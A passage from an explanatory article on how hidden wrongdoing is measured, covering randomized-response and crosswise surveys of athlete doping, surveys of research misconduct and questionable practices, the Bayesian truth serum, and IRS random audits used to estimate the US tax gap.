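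Athletes who answered "yes" without reading the question are a more serious possibility. If about 22% did so, a true prevalence of 20% would produce an estimate of 43.6%. After the researchers removed the fastest answers, which were mostly "yes", the Daegu estimate was 31.4%, and about 11% of athletes answering this way would be enough to raise 20% to that figure. Unrecorded birthdays could also inflate the estimate. Petróczi and colleagues point out that many births in parts of Africa and Asia go unregistered, and that official forms often give 1 January instead. An athlete who thought of someone with that date would be sent to the harmless question and would truthfully answer "yes".

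In Doha, the supplement question limits how much of the doping estimate this explanation can account for. For a true doping rate of 10.6% to produce the estimate of 57.1%, about 41% of athletes would have had to answer "yes" regardless. If the same share did so on the supplement question, the survey's estimate of 70.1% would correspond to true supplement use of only about 33%, which is less than the 37% of athletes who reported on their testing forms that they had taken supplements in the previous few days. The 10.6% figure is therefore hard to defend, unless athletes answered "yes" regardless much more often on one question than on the other. The Daegu survey had no supplement question, so a true doping rate near 20% remains possible there.

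Randomized response is used to reduce self-protective answers, but any that remain push the estimate down. If 60% of athletes had doped and one in five of those dopers always answered "no", the estimate would be 45%. A result like the one from Daegu could therefore come from a true rate of 20% with many careless "yes" answers, or from a true rate of 60% with some dopers answering "no" to protect themselves.

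### Testing surveys on people whose answers are known

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by surveying people whose true answers they already know. Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, used 552 face-to-face interviews with people German courts had convicted of minor crimes. Everyone should have admitted to a conviction, but fewer than 60% did. People who answered through randomized response were no more likely to admit it than people who answered directly. Experienced interviewers got more truthful answers than less experienced ones when they asked directly, but less truthful answers when they used randomized response.

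Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, ran a similar test in the Netherlands on people already caught committing social security fraud. The interviewers didn't know the respondents had been caught. Petróczi and colleagues note that many respondents still denied the fraud, and that such a test may be too easy because people who have been caught have less reason to lie than people who haven't.

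Another limitation of a sample made up entirely of guilty people is that it cannot show how many innocent people would appear guilty. It shows only how many guilty people deny what they did, which gives the sensitivity of the survey question.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, by contrast, asked about things that almost nobody has experienced. Their survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel included questions about whether respondents had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. A third of the respondents answered directly. The rest used the crosswise model, a newer form of randomized response that many researchers by then preferred.

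In the crosswise model, people consider two questions, such as "Have you ever received a donated organ?" and "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?" They report only whether their two answers are the same or different, so neither response is an obvious admission. The estimate comes from Warner's formula, with the share answering "same" replacing the share answering "true", and p as the probability of a "yes" to the birthday question.

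When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received an organ, and 2 of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model estimated the rates at 8% and 5%, respectively. Its estimate for excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the one from direct questions. Most researchers would have taken that difference as a sign of greater honesty, but after the organ result it can't safely be interpreted that way.

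Random answers also pull crosswise estimates towards 50%, by the same formula as before. For a trait that nobody has, the estimate is half the share of people who answer at random, so the 8% and 5% would correspond to about 16% and 10% of respondents answering at random. Höglinger and Diekmann found several possible causes, including people rushing through the instructions and birthday questions that did not produce the expected share of "yes" answers. None of them accounted for the whole error.

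### Honest and dishonest players in one survey

Researchers can measure both kinds of error in the same group only if it includes both guilty and innocent people. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, created such a group by giving people a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each to one of two dice games with a $2 prize.

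In the first game, players privately predicted the result of a roll and later reported whether they had been right. Nobody could tell whether a particular player was lying, but only one in six should have won. If 417 out of 1,000 players claim the prize when about 167 should have won it, about 250 have cheated. In the second game, players won by rolling a six on a digital die. The researchers recorded each roll without telling the players, who could easily guess that they were doing so.

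Later in the survey, the researchers asked players whether they had reported their result honestly. Each player answered either directly or through one of three indirect methods:

| | Prediction game | Roll-a-six game |
|---|---|---|
| True share of cheaters | about 25% | about 5% |
| Direct question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Unrelated question model | under 5% | about 5% |
| Forced response | under 5% | slightly below 0% |
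| Crosswise model | about 15% | about 13% |

Researchers who compare survey methods usually lack a true figure like the one in the first row. They often assume that the method with the highest estimate is the most accurate, because people have reasons to deny bad behaviour and little reason to invent it. This assumption holds in the prediction game but fails in the roll-a-six game, where the crosswise model gave the highest estimate, at more than twice the true rate.

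The rule also leads to the wrong explanation for the crosswise model's success in the prediction game. The model got admissions from just under 30% of the cheaters, compared with 10% for direct questions, but it also counted 10.7% of honest players as cheaters. Because honest players made up three quarters of the sample, they contributed about 8 of the 15 percentage points of estimated cheating. More than half of the estimate was therefore error, which happened to move it closer to the truth. In the other game, the model counted 11.9% of honest players as cheaters, and this error moved the estimate further from the truth.

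The 2011 doping surveys used the unrelated question model. It produced few false admissions in the experiment, so the design does not automatically generate high rates. The experiment assigned the sensitive question by the first digit of an acquaintance's house number, which avoided the problem of missing birthdays. However, only about 15% of cheaters in the prediction game admitted cheating under this model, which was not clearly better than direct questioning. If dopers behaved in the same way, the true rates in Daegu and Doha would be higher than the survey estimates. But the players were internet users who had cheated for $2, so their answers are weak evidence of how athletes would weigh a threat to their careers.

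The roll-a-six game also suggests that protecting respondents' privacy can make them less honest. About 70% of cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly, more than with any indirect method, although most of these differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that players who knew the researchers could check their answers felt obliged to tell the truth, and that some used the privacy of the indirect methods to lie safely.

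These findings weaken much of the evidence for the crosswise model. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared results for 141 questions and found that crosswise estimates averaged 4.88 percentage points higher than direct ones. For a rare behaviour, random answers from about 10% of people could produce a gap of that size even if nobody became more honest. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, designed a study to separate random answering from greater honesty, and they used the results to defend the model.

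Supporters of the crosswise model also cite an experiment in which it accurately estimated a known rate that direct questions greatly underestimated. But errors in individual answers can cancel out and leave the total correct. When Höglinger and Diekmann compared answers about school qualifications with what the same people had reported earlier, the crosswise total was close to the truth only because false admissions almost equalled false denials.

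This doesn't mean that higher estimates are usually wrong. In the German experiment with elite athletes, the indirect method raised the estimate for doping but not the one for illegal drugs, whereas random answers would have raised both. A higher estimate is more convincing when the same survey also produces an accurate estimate for something people have no reason to lie about.

### Designs that detect non-compliance

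Some surveys test whether people follow the instructions. The cheater detection model does this by splitting respondents into two groups with different odds of being told to answer "yes" regardless of the truth. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* tried it on recreational triathletes in Frankfurt in 2014. In one group, a quarter of the athletes were assigned by birthday to answer the doping question, and the other three quarters were told to answer "yes" regardless. At least 75% of that group should have answered "yes", but only 29% did. In the other group, a quarter were told to answer "yes" regardless, and 18% of the whole group answered "yes".

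With two groups, researchers can estimate two unknowns. The result was 11.9% honest dopers, 23.2% honest non-dopers and 64.9% who always answered "no". The survey could not correct for this non-compliance because nobody knows how many of those who always answered "no" had doped, so the true rate could be anything from 11.9% to 76.8%. Ulrich and colleagues argue that this design provokes the problem by telling clean athletes to give an answer that sounds like a confession. They are only partly right that the unrelated question model avoids it. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer*, point out that "yes" is still the incriminating answer in that model, so a worried respondent may say "no" to either question.

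Sayed and colleagues developed their version of the crosswise model for WADA. Respondents memorise a number from one list and later check whether it appears in a second list, which avoids the problems with using birthdays. Half of the sample has a high chance of finding the number, and the other half has a correspondingly low chance. If everyone follows the instructions, the share answering "same" in the first group should match the share answering "different" in the second.

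For example, if 10% of people have used a drug and the chances of finding the number are 80% and 20% in the two halves of the sample, both shares should be 26%. If one person in ten always chooses "same" without reading, the shares become 33.4% and 23.4%, and the mismatch reveals the problem. If those people choose at random instead, both shares rise to 28.4%, so the test detects no problem even though estimated drug use rises from 10% to 14%. Sayed and colleagues show that the test also misses people who work out which answer is safer and choose it in either half.

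Three online studies of drug use and Covid rule-breaking, with about 5,700 people in total, found little or no sign of non-compliance. Their estimates were higher than those from direct questions when the topic was sensitive, and similar when it was harmless. This is encouraging, but the test for non-compliance cannot rule out random answers, which probably caused much of the error in the organ survey. The studies did include one question to which everyone's true answer was "yes", and this kind of check does catch random answers. Höglinger and Diekmann used organ transplants for the same purpose, and Petróczi and colleagues suggest asking competing athletes whether they have retired from sport.

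Most doping surveys have lacked such checks. According to the 2026 review, non-compliance averaged almost 29% in the few studies that reported it. Non-compliance at that rate could change the results substantially. Suppose a survey using the unrelated question model estimates past-year doping at 14%, close to the pooled figure for competitive athletes. If 29% of respondents answered at random, the survey could produce that estimate even if nobody had doped. If they always answered "no" instead, the doping rate among the other athletes would be about 30%.

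Petróczi and colleagues propose a direct test in which researchers would survey about 500 athletes and analyse hair samples from the same people for a specific drug, such as anabolic steroids, over the same period. Researchers would compare only the two group totals, so they would not need to link samples to individual answers. Hair analysis misses some use, so the comparison would not give the exact prevalence, but it would show whether a survey result of 40% came from a group in which the laboratory found drugs in 40% of samples or in 10%.

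## Surveys of researchers about their own and colleagues' misconduct

Surveys about research misconduct face the same problem of false answers as doping surveys, but they have an extra source of information because researchers can report on their colleagues as well as themselves.

Most official definitions of misconduct cover fabrication (inventing data or results), falsification (deliberately distorting them) and plagiarism (copying someone's words or ideas without credit). Honest mistakes don't count. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) leaves out plagiarism because it does not distort scientific knowledge, and most of the figures below also exclude it.

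Questionable research practices lie between misconduct and good practice. A researcher might stop collecting data as soon as the result looks right, or publish only the studies that worked. These practices can mislead readers as badly as fraud, but some have innocent explanations, and many more people admit to them than to fraud. A misconduct rate that includes them can therefore be very high.

### Official findings and retractions

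In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. Universities and other institutions investigate first, and ORI then reviews their work and decides whether to make a finding of its own. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) give these figures:

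| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases closed after an institution's investigation | 80 | 127 |
| – ORI made a finding of misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| – Institution found misconduct, ORI made no finding of its own | 43 | 82 |
| – No misconduct found | 31 | 43 |

ORI usually makes about ten findings a year, and the two in 2025 were the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). The drop drew attention to staff cuts and leadership changes at the office, according to the same article. ORI's findings fell by two thirds between the two years, but the total rises from 49 to 84 when the cases that ORI left to the institutions are included. Neither trend is good evidence of how researchers behaved, because many of the cases began in earlier years and all of them began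 with an allegation.

Fanelli cites two older estimates of the rate of misconduct confirmed by the US government, one case per 100,000 scientists and one per 10,000. The rate was far higher in the US Food and Drug Administration's routine audits of clinical study data between 1977 and 1990, which judged 2% of the investigators guilty of serious misconduct.

Retraction rates count papers instead of people. Journals retract papers to warn readers that the findings are unreliable, but the cause may be an honest error. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers and an annual rate that passed 20 per 10,000 (0.2%) in 2022. Mass retractions can change the numbers suddenly, as in 2023, when a chart in The Scientist shows a spike of almost 8,000 retractions in the health and life sciences.

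Rates also depend on how hard publishers look. Jonas Oppenlaender, a researcher at the University of Oulu, compared publishers using data up to early 2026 and found rates of 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 6.21 at Wiley. The highest rate among all the publishers compared was around a hundred times the lowest. In an article reposted by Library Learning Space, Oppenlaender attributes the differences partly to editorial cultures and detection strategies.

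### What researchers admit

Fanelli combined surveys from 1986 to 2005, most of them American. In seven of them, researchers reported whether they had ever fabricated, falsified or altered data to improve a result. Between 0.3% and 4.9% admitted it, with a pooled estimate of 1.97% (95% interval 0.86–4.45%). The pooled estimate is 200 to 2,000 times the rates of confirmed cases, although those rates and the surveys do not cover the same period or exactly the same acts.

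The estimate depended heavily on wording, and fell to 1.06% when Fanelli kept only the questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". Researchers were more willing to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than reporting results they knew to be untrue. Some probably did not regard what they had done as falsification, and some may have been right, since removing a faulty measurement also modifies the results.

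Fanelli argues that the true rate must be higher than 2%, because scientists have strong reasons to hide fraud and almost none to admit to fraud they did not commit. Two surveys of young biomedical researchers in California support the first point. In one, 4.9% of trainees said they had modified results, but 81% said they would be prepared to cherry-pick, omit or invent data to get a grant or a publication. The gap between the two figures does not measure how many lied, because the second question also covers much milder acts than fabrication, and people may not do what they say they are prepared to do. Fanelli's argument also ignores false admissions from careless answers, which can matter a great deal when the true rate is only 1% or 2%.

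Later surveys have produced results similar to Fanelli's. According to *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), the earlier literature, including a more recent systematic review, shows that about 2–3% of researchers admit misconduct and up to 15.5% have observed it in others.

### The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity

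Gopalakrishna and colleagues obtained higher figures from one of the largest surveys on the subject. They tried to invite every academic researcher in the Netherlands, from PhD candidates to professors in all fields, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. An outside company sent the invitations and passed on only anonymous answers. Gopalakrishna's team used randomized response to ask about fabrication and falsification. They asked directly about 11 questionable practices, with answers on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). All questions covered the previous three years.

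| In the previous three years | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 4.3% | 2.9–5.7% |
| Falsification | 4.2% | 2.8–5.6% |
| Either of the two | 8.3% | 6.2–10.3% |
| At least one questionable practice, rated 5 or higher | 51.3% | 50.1–52.5% |

An estimate of 8.3% is about four times Fanelli's 1.97%, although the surveys Fanelli pooled used different recall periods. Randomized response may have encouraged honesty, but this can't be checked because no group in the survey answered the same two questions directly. Fanelli describes a small test from 1998 in which some economists at a conference answered directly and others tossed a coin first. The coin toss did not raise the rate of admission. False positives could also explain the higher estimate. If random answers pull this survey's estimates towards 50%, as they do in several of the designs described earlier, about 9% of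 respondents answering at random could produce an estimated fabrication rate of 4.3% even if nobody had fabricated anything.

Results for separate fields are even less reliable. In the arts and humanities, the estimates are 0.7% for fabrication and 6.1% for falsification, but 8.4% for either. The true rate for either can't exceed the sum of the true rates for each, so the excess must come from the noise that randomized response adds.

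The larger uncertainty is who took part. Universities changed their minds as the project was starting, lead researcher Gowri Gopalakrishna said in UKrant's *UG refuses to cooperate on national ‘sloppy science’ survey*. Only eight of the 22 Dutch universities and university medical centres supported it. Ad Valvas, VU Amsterdam's newspaper, lists them as five universities (Nijmegen, Tilburg, Maastricht and the two in Amsterdam) and three medical centres. Lex Bouter, who founded the project, had assured university leaders that it would not rank institutions by misbehaviour, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Frustrated ambitions*. Eindhoven's board was among those that decided not to encourage staff to take part. Cursor's *Eindhoven Executive Board also waived an active call for an integrity survey* reports that one of the boards' reasons was the survey's negative approach.

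For the institutions that did not help, the researchers collected email addresses from websites and a publication database. They could not tell how many of those addresses belonged to eligible people, so they calculated a response rate only for the eight supporting institutions, where it was 21.2%. Respondents from supporting institutions were about as likely to admit misconduct as the others, which is mildly reassuring about the universities that refused, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

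The survey estimate covers only the researchers who answered. If researchers who had fabricated or falsified data were half as likely to respond as everyone else, an estimate of 8.3% among respondents would mean a true rate of 15.3%. If they were twice as likely to respond, perhaps because the topic interested them, the true rate would be 4.3%. Randomized response cannot correct for this difference in response rates, because it protects only people who take part.

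### Why reports about colleagues are not prevalence

Fanelli also pooled 12 surveys that asked researchers whether they personally knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or altered data. In these surveys, 14.12% said yes, about seven times the roughly 2% who admitted doing it themselves. Several researchers can know of the same offender, so the 14% is not an estimate of how many researchers commit misconduct, and its difference from the 2% does not show how many lied about their own.

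If each researcher knows the work of n colleagues, notices every offence, and offenders are spread evenly across science, then

share who know of an offender = 1 − (1 − prevalence)ⁿ

With 20 colleagues each, a prevalence of 0.75% is enough for 14% of researchers to know of an offender. The answer changes considerably with the number of colleagues and the share of offenders they notice:

| Colleagues whose work each researcher knows | Prevalence if they notice every offender | Prevalence if they notice one in four |
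|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 0.75% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The surveys measured neither quantity, so the 14% is compatible with rates from well under 1% to more than 10%. It is also compatible with the admission rate being accurate. If 2% of researchers had offended and every researcher knew all about the work of 20 colleagues, a third of researchers would know of an offender. The observed 14% would then mean that researchers notice about four in ten of the offenders among those colleagues. The gap between the two kinds of survey is therefore not evidence that anyone lied about their own conduct.

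In a 2005 survey, Titus and others asked only one researcher in each department, to avoid counting the same incident more than once. Fanelli reports that 5.2% of respondents had observed fabrication or falsification in their department in the past three years. This is a rate per department. If each department had 20 researchers and the respondent knew of every case, the rate per researcher would be about 0.3%. Fanelli points out that one person will not know of every case, so the real figure should be higher.

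Observers can also be wrong. In one survey, 24% of the incidents respondents described did not meet the US federal definition of misconduct. Researchers may judge colleagues more harshly than themselves, and someone who sees only a suspicious graph may not know the explanation for it.

These reports are more useful for showing why official counts are low. In the survey by Titus and others, respondents had reported 24% of the suspected cases themselves, and someone else had reported another 33%. More than 40% went unreported even though a colleague had noticed them. These figures include plagiarism.

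### Rewarding honest answers

In a 2012 study, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to get researchers to answer more honestly about their own research practices. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, from leaving out some of a study's measurements to falsifying data. 2,155 responded, but a third of those did not finish. John and her colleagues promised everyone a donation to charity, and told a randomly chosen group that the donation would be larger if their answers were more truthful, as judged by a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum.

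Prelec had published the method in 2004. It rewards honest answers to questions that nobody can check, such as those about private opinions or past behaviour. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the scoring rule:

score for an answer = log(share of respondents who gave it ÷ average share that respondents predicted)

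The average is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n predictions. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted, and below zero if it is less common. In the full method, respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

The rule favours honesty because people tend to treat their own behaviour as evidence about others. Suppose the question is whether a psychologist has ever rounded down a result to make it look statistically significant. Those who have done so predict that 40% of their colleagues will say "yes", while those who haven't predict 20%. Each group also knows that the other predicts differently. Someone who has rounded down believes that 40% is the right figure and that the group's average prediction, dragged down by everyone else, will be too low. For that person, "yes" should turn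 out to be surprisingly common. Taking each person's prediction as the true share, the expected scores (in natural logarithms) are:

| | Has rounded down | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| Own prediction of the share answering "yes" | 40% | 20% |
| Average prediction they expect from the whole group | 26% | 23% |
| Expected score for answering "yes" | +0.42 | −0.14 |
| Expected score for answering "no" | −0.17 | +0.06 |

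Both do best by telling the truth, even though both believe "no" is the more common answer. A rule that rewarded the most popular answer would push the first person to lie.

The proof assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, update them correctly in light of their own behaviour, and expect everyone else to answer truthfully. It also assumes a sample so large that no single answer affects the totals. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions. For example, people with the same behaviour make quite different predictions, and if enough people lie, honest answers may no longer earn the best score. Lehmann (2024), reviewing such scoring methods, suggests that simpler ones may be easier to test and use.

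The psychologists in the experiment did not have to work any of this out. They received no details of the formula, only the claim that it rewarded honesty and a link to Prelec's article. What mattered was whether they believed it and cared about the donation. The table shows the share who admitted five of the ten practices:

| | Ordinary donation | Truth-dependent donation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's measurements | 63.4% | 66.5% |
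| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive clearly raised admissions for only two practices, stopping data collection early and falsely claiming to have predicted a result. The admission rate for falsifying data almost tripled, but so few respondents admitted it that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Increases tended to be proportionally larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as expected if the incentive made people more honest. But this pattern is weaker without the falsification question, and the true answers were unknown.

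Weaver and Prelec ran a better test of the scoring method by asking 133 people whether they recognised 72 names and terms, 24 of which were invented, so any claim to recognise those had to be false. People who could earn $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid ten cents for every item a person claimed to recognise. However, the lies in this survey were claims to general knowledge, whereas a scientist who hides fraud is denying something they did and has a career to protect.

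John, Loewenstein and Prelec also published estimates much higher than the admission rates. They asked respondents to guess what share of psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. They used these guesses to make two further estimates of prevalence, which they averaged with the admission rate. For falsifying data, the average was 9%, compared with the 1.7% who admitted it. The claim that nearly one psychologist in ten had falsified data therefore came mostly from what psychologists believed about each other.

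### Lifetime counts and question wording

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, tested how well people can make such guesses. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate how often the ten practices occurred across all the hypothesis tests that scientists carry out. These estimates should have been much lower than the share of scientists who had ever used each practice, because a scientist who has used a practice once has usually not used it in every test. Instead, the estimates nearly matched the American admission rates. The students seem to have judged how familiar or plausible each practice sounded, regardless of what they were asked.

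Fiedler and Schwarz also objected to the questions. A careful psychologist who runs many minor checks can't publish them all, and would have to answer "yes" when asked about leaving out some of a study's measurements. They changed that question to ask about measurements "relevant for a finding" and adjusted six others in similar ways. Their main objection was that the American survey counted people who had ever done something, then treated the result as a measure of how common the practice was in research. They point out that nearly everyone has been inside a church at some time, but that doesn't show how many people attend.

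In a survey of 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association, about 35% of the membership, respondents who admitted a questionable research practice also estimated the percentage of their published findings it had affected. At some point, 47% had claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected about 10% of findings. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across the ten practices, the share of people who admitted a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

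The American and German percentages describe different populations, so the German survey shows that the American one overstated the number of people involved only to the extent that its wording was unclear. A university that wants to know how many of its researchers have cheated needs the American percentage, while a reader deciding whether to trust a paper needs the German one. The German percentages rely on people remembering how often they bent the rules over a whole career. A yes-or-no question, however, may miss some people who rarely did so. In a smaller survey of 133 conference attendees by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, people admitted to an average of 6.0 out of 25 practices when they could answer "once or twice", but only 3.8 when they had to choose between "yes" and "no".

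The distinction also affects comparisons with retractions. If 2% of researchers have fabricated data, each in one of 20 papers, then about 0.1% of papers contain fabricated data, which is half the retraction rate for 2022. If they did it in half of their papers, the share would be 1%. Fanelli notes that most known offenders had done it more than once, but repeat offenders may be easier to catch.

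More recent surveys have asked researchers how often they engage in questionable practices, as well as whether they do. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and concluded that many use questionable practices but few do so systematically. Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026), in *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, surveyed 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities and found that they admitted to practices they did not consider serious. Self-reports may therefore capture minor misconduct more completely than serious misconduct.

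Surveys are still hard to compare because they define misconduct differently. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* (2025), a survey at a university in Ethiopia, had a response rate of 82%, far above the Dutch survey's. But it counted breaches of research ethics, authorship disputes and conflicts of interest as misconduct alongside fabrication, and one of the most common admissions, at 17.2%, was failing to obtain proper informed consent. Nazarovets (2026), in *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate*, reviewed 229 survey and interview studies from 2016 to 2025 and found that most, by contrast, had detailed questions about severe violations and few about routine ones.

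*Indirect measurement of research misconduct among Iranian postgraduate students of medical sciences* (2026) used another indirect design, the unmatched count technique, which is related to the single sample count from the doping surveys. One group reports how many statements in a harmless list are true of them, and another group gets the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. Because both groups count the harmless statements, forgetting some of them should lower both averages about equally and largely cancel out, which the single sample count could not ensure. The technique still can't detect respondents who deliberately leave out the sensitive statement.

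## Random tax audits

Surveys record only what people choose to report, but a tax agency can demand bank statements and receipts from anyone who files a return. Ordinary audits target people the agency suspects. Random audits thoroughly check cases chosen by chance, so their results also describe taxpayers who weren't audited. Because taxpayers are legally obliged to cooperate, low response rates are much less of a problem than in surveys of researchers.

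The IRS began its first large random audit programme, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP), in 1964. Its successor, the National Research Program (NRP), started with tax returns for 2001.

### How a few audits represent everyone

Both programmes used stratified random samples, with groups based on features such as reported income and self-employment. The IRS deliberately takes more than a proportional share from some groups. Of the roughly 153,000 returns it planned to audit for 1994, about 120,000 were to cover businesses, according to GAO. To undo this oversampling, it weights each group's results:

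estimated total = sum over groups of (returns in the group ÷ returns audited) × amount found

Suppose a country has 9,000 employees and 1,000 self-employed people. Of the employees, 5% underpay their tax, by $500 each. Half of the self-employed underpay, by $4,000 each. In all, 950 people (9.5%) underpay a total of $2,225,000. The tax office can afford 200 audits. It could audit 100 randomly chosen people from each group, or it could audit the 200 returns that look most suspicious. If the auditors find every violation, the results might be:

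| | Random sample | Suspicion-driven sample |
|---|---|---|
| Employees: violations / audits | 5 / 100 | 10 / 20 |
| Self-employed: violations / audits | 50 / 100 | 150 / 180 |
| Share of audits that find a violation | 27.5% | 80% |
| Estimated rate after weighting the groups | 9.5% | 53.3% |
| Unpaid tax found | $202,500 | $605,000 |

In the random sample, each audited employee represents 90 employees, and each audited self-employed person represents 10. The violations therefore represent 450 employees and 500 self-employed people, which gives the true rate of 9.5%.

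Weighting can't correct the other sample, because the office also picked the people who looked most suspicious within each group. Its 160 violations show only that between 160 and 9,960 of the 10,000 taxpayers underpaid. But auditing that sample turned up three times as much unpaid tax, which is why tax agencies don't audit only at random.

Oversampling the self-employed hardly improves the estimate of how many people underpay, but it makes the estimate of how much they owe much more precise, because the self-employed account for 90% of the missing money. A simple random sample of 200 people would include only about 20 self-employed people, and the standard error of the total owed would be about $0.6 million. Sampling 100 people from each group reduces the standard error to about $0.2 million.

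### The burden on honest taxpayers

TCMP auditors checked every line of a return, and taxpayers had to produce records for each one even if nothing looked wrong. The last completed round for individuals covered about 50,000 returns for 1988. In 1991 the IRS proposed a smaller programme because critics called the audits costly, intrusive and slow to produce results. GAO (1995) found that these complaints did not justify the change, and the IRS planned its largest study yet for 1994, to get figures for separate regions and industries and for small corporations and partnerships.

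Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers objected. On 23 October 1995 the IRS postponed the study indefinitely, citing its budget, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996). It never carried the study out. GAO calculated that the IRS could have dropped up to 119,000 of the 153,000 returns by accepting less precise results, covering fewer types of return and leaving out taxpayers who looked compliant to its auditors. Leaving out those taxpayers would have made the estimate depend on the auditors' first impressions.

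Random audits burden the honest taxpayers in the sample, but they can spare other honest taxpayers an audit. From 1969 the IRS used the results to build formulas that pick returns for ordinary audits. The share of ordinary audits that changed nothing fell from over 46% to about 15% in 1992. After the random audits stopped, the formulas went out of date. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports that the share rose from about 19% for returns filed in 1994 to 24% for 1998 returns. Changes in tax law and taxpayers' behaviour may have contributed, but new random audits would have helped the formulas track those changes.

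The IRS designed the NRP to burden taxpayers less. For 2001 it planned to review about 49,000 of 129 million individual returns, starting with information it could get without contacting anyone, such as employers' and banks' reports, vehicle registrations and child custody records. It expected to accept about 8,000 returns on that basis and to settle another 9,000 by letter. The rest would need a face-to-face audit, but usually only of the lines that staff could not verify otherwise.

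This approach could miss violations on lines that looked correct. The IRS therefore planned line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns in the sample to measure the error from the lighter checks and correct for it.

The sample has shrunk considerably since then, as the figures in GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) show:

| Tax year | Approximate number of returns |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
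| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

From 2006 the IRS pooled three years of audits to keep its estimates precise. In 2016 it cut the audits to save money and sampled only returns that claimed certain tax credits.

Small samples are a particular problem for estimating evasion among people with the highest incomes. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) warns that a sample of people reporting at least $5 million may include none of the few very large evaders. If one in 200 of these returns hides an enormous sum, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of including no such return. Estimates from such samples would be right on average, but most would be too low and a few far too high.

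### What the US audits show

For 2014–2016, the IRS estimated a gross tax gap of $496 billion a year, or 15% of the $3.3 trillion owed. It expected to collect $68 billion of the gap eventually. The largest part, $278 billion, was income tax that individuals underreported on returns they filed on time. This figure comes from the random audits, with a large adjustment for income that auditors fail to find.

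Much of the rest comes from other methods. The IRS can count late payments directly, and it uses census data to estimate the tax owed by people who don't file. For corporate income tax, it relies on ordinary audits and adjusts the results statistically because it chose those companies on suspicion. It leaves out tax on illegal activities and has no reliable estimate for corporations that don't file. It publishes no margin of error for the total because it uses so many methods.

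The $696 billion for 2022 is a projection. For individuals, the IRS assumed that people misreported each kind of income at the same rate as in 2014–2016, and scaled up the missing tax in line with the amounts they reported for 2022. It made similar assumptions for other underreported tax. Together, these kinds of underreporting make up $539 billion of the total. The IRS announced that voluntary compliance had remained steady at 85%, but that result mostly follows from its assumptions, so the projection can't show whether people became more or less honest.

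Small changes between years mean little for the same reason. The projected gap fell by $12 billion from 2021 to 2022, which is less than the IRS's $20 billion revision to the 2021 figure. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the think tank Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, shows that the IRS raised that figure from $688 billion to $708 billion.

The audits are more informative about which kinds of income people misreport. US employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and taxpayers declare those wages with 99% accuracy, according to Barry Johnson, formerly the IRS's chief data and analytics officer (*Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). When the IRS receives little or no information about income from anyone else, taxpayers misreport about 55% of it. This category includes much of the income of sole proprietors,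 who own an unincorporated business by themselves.

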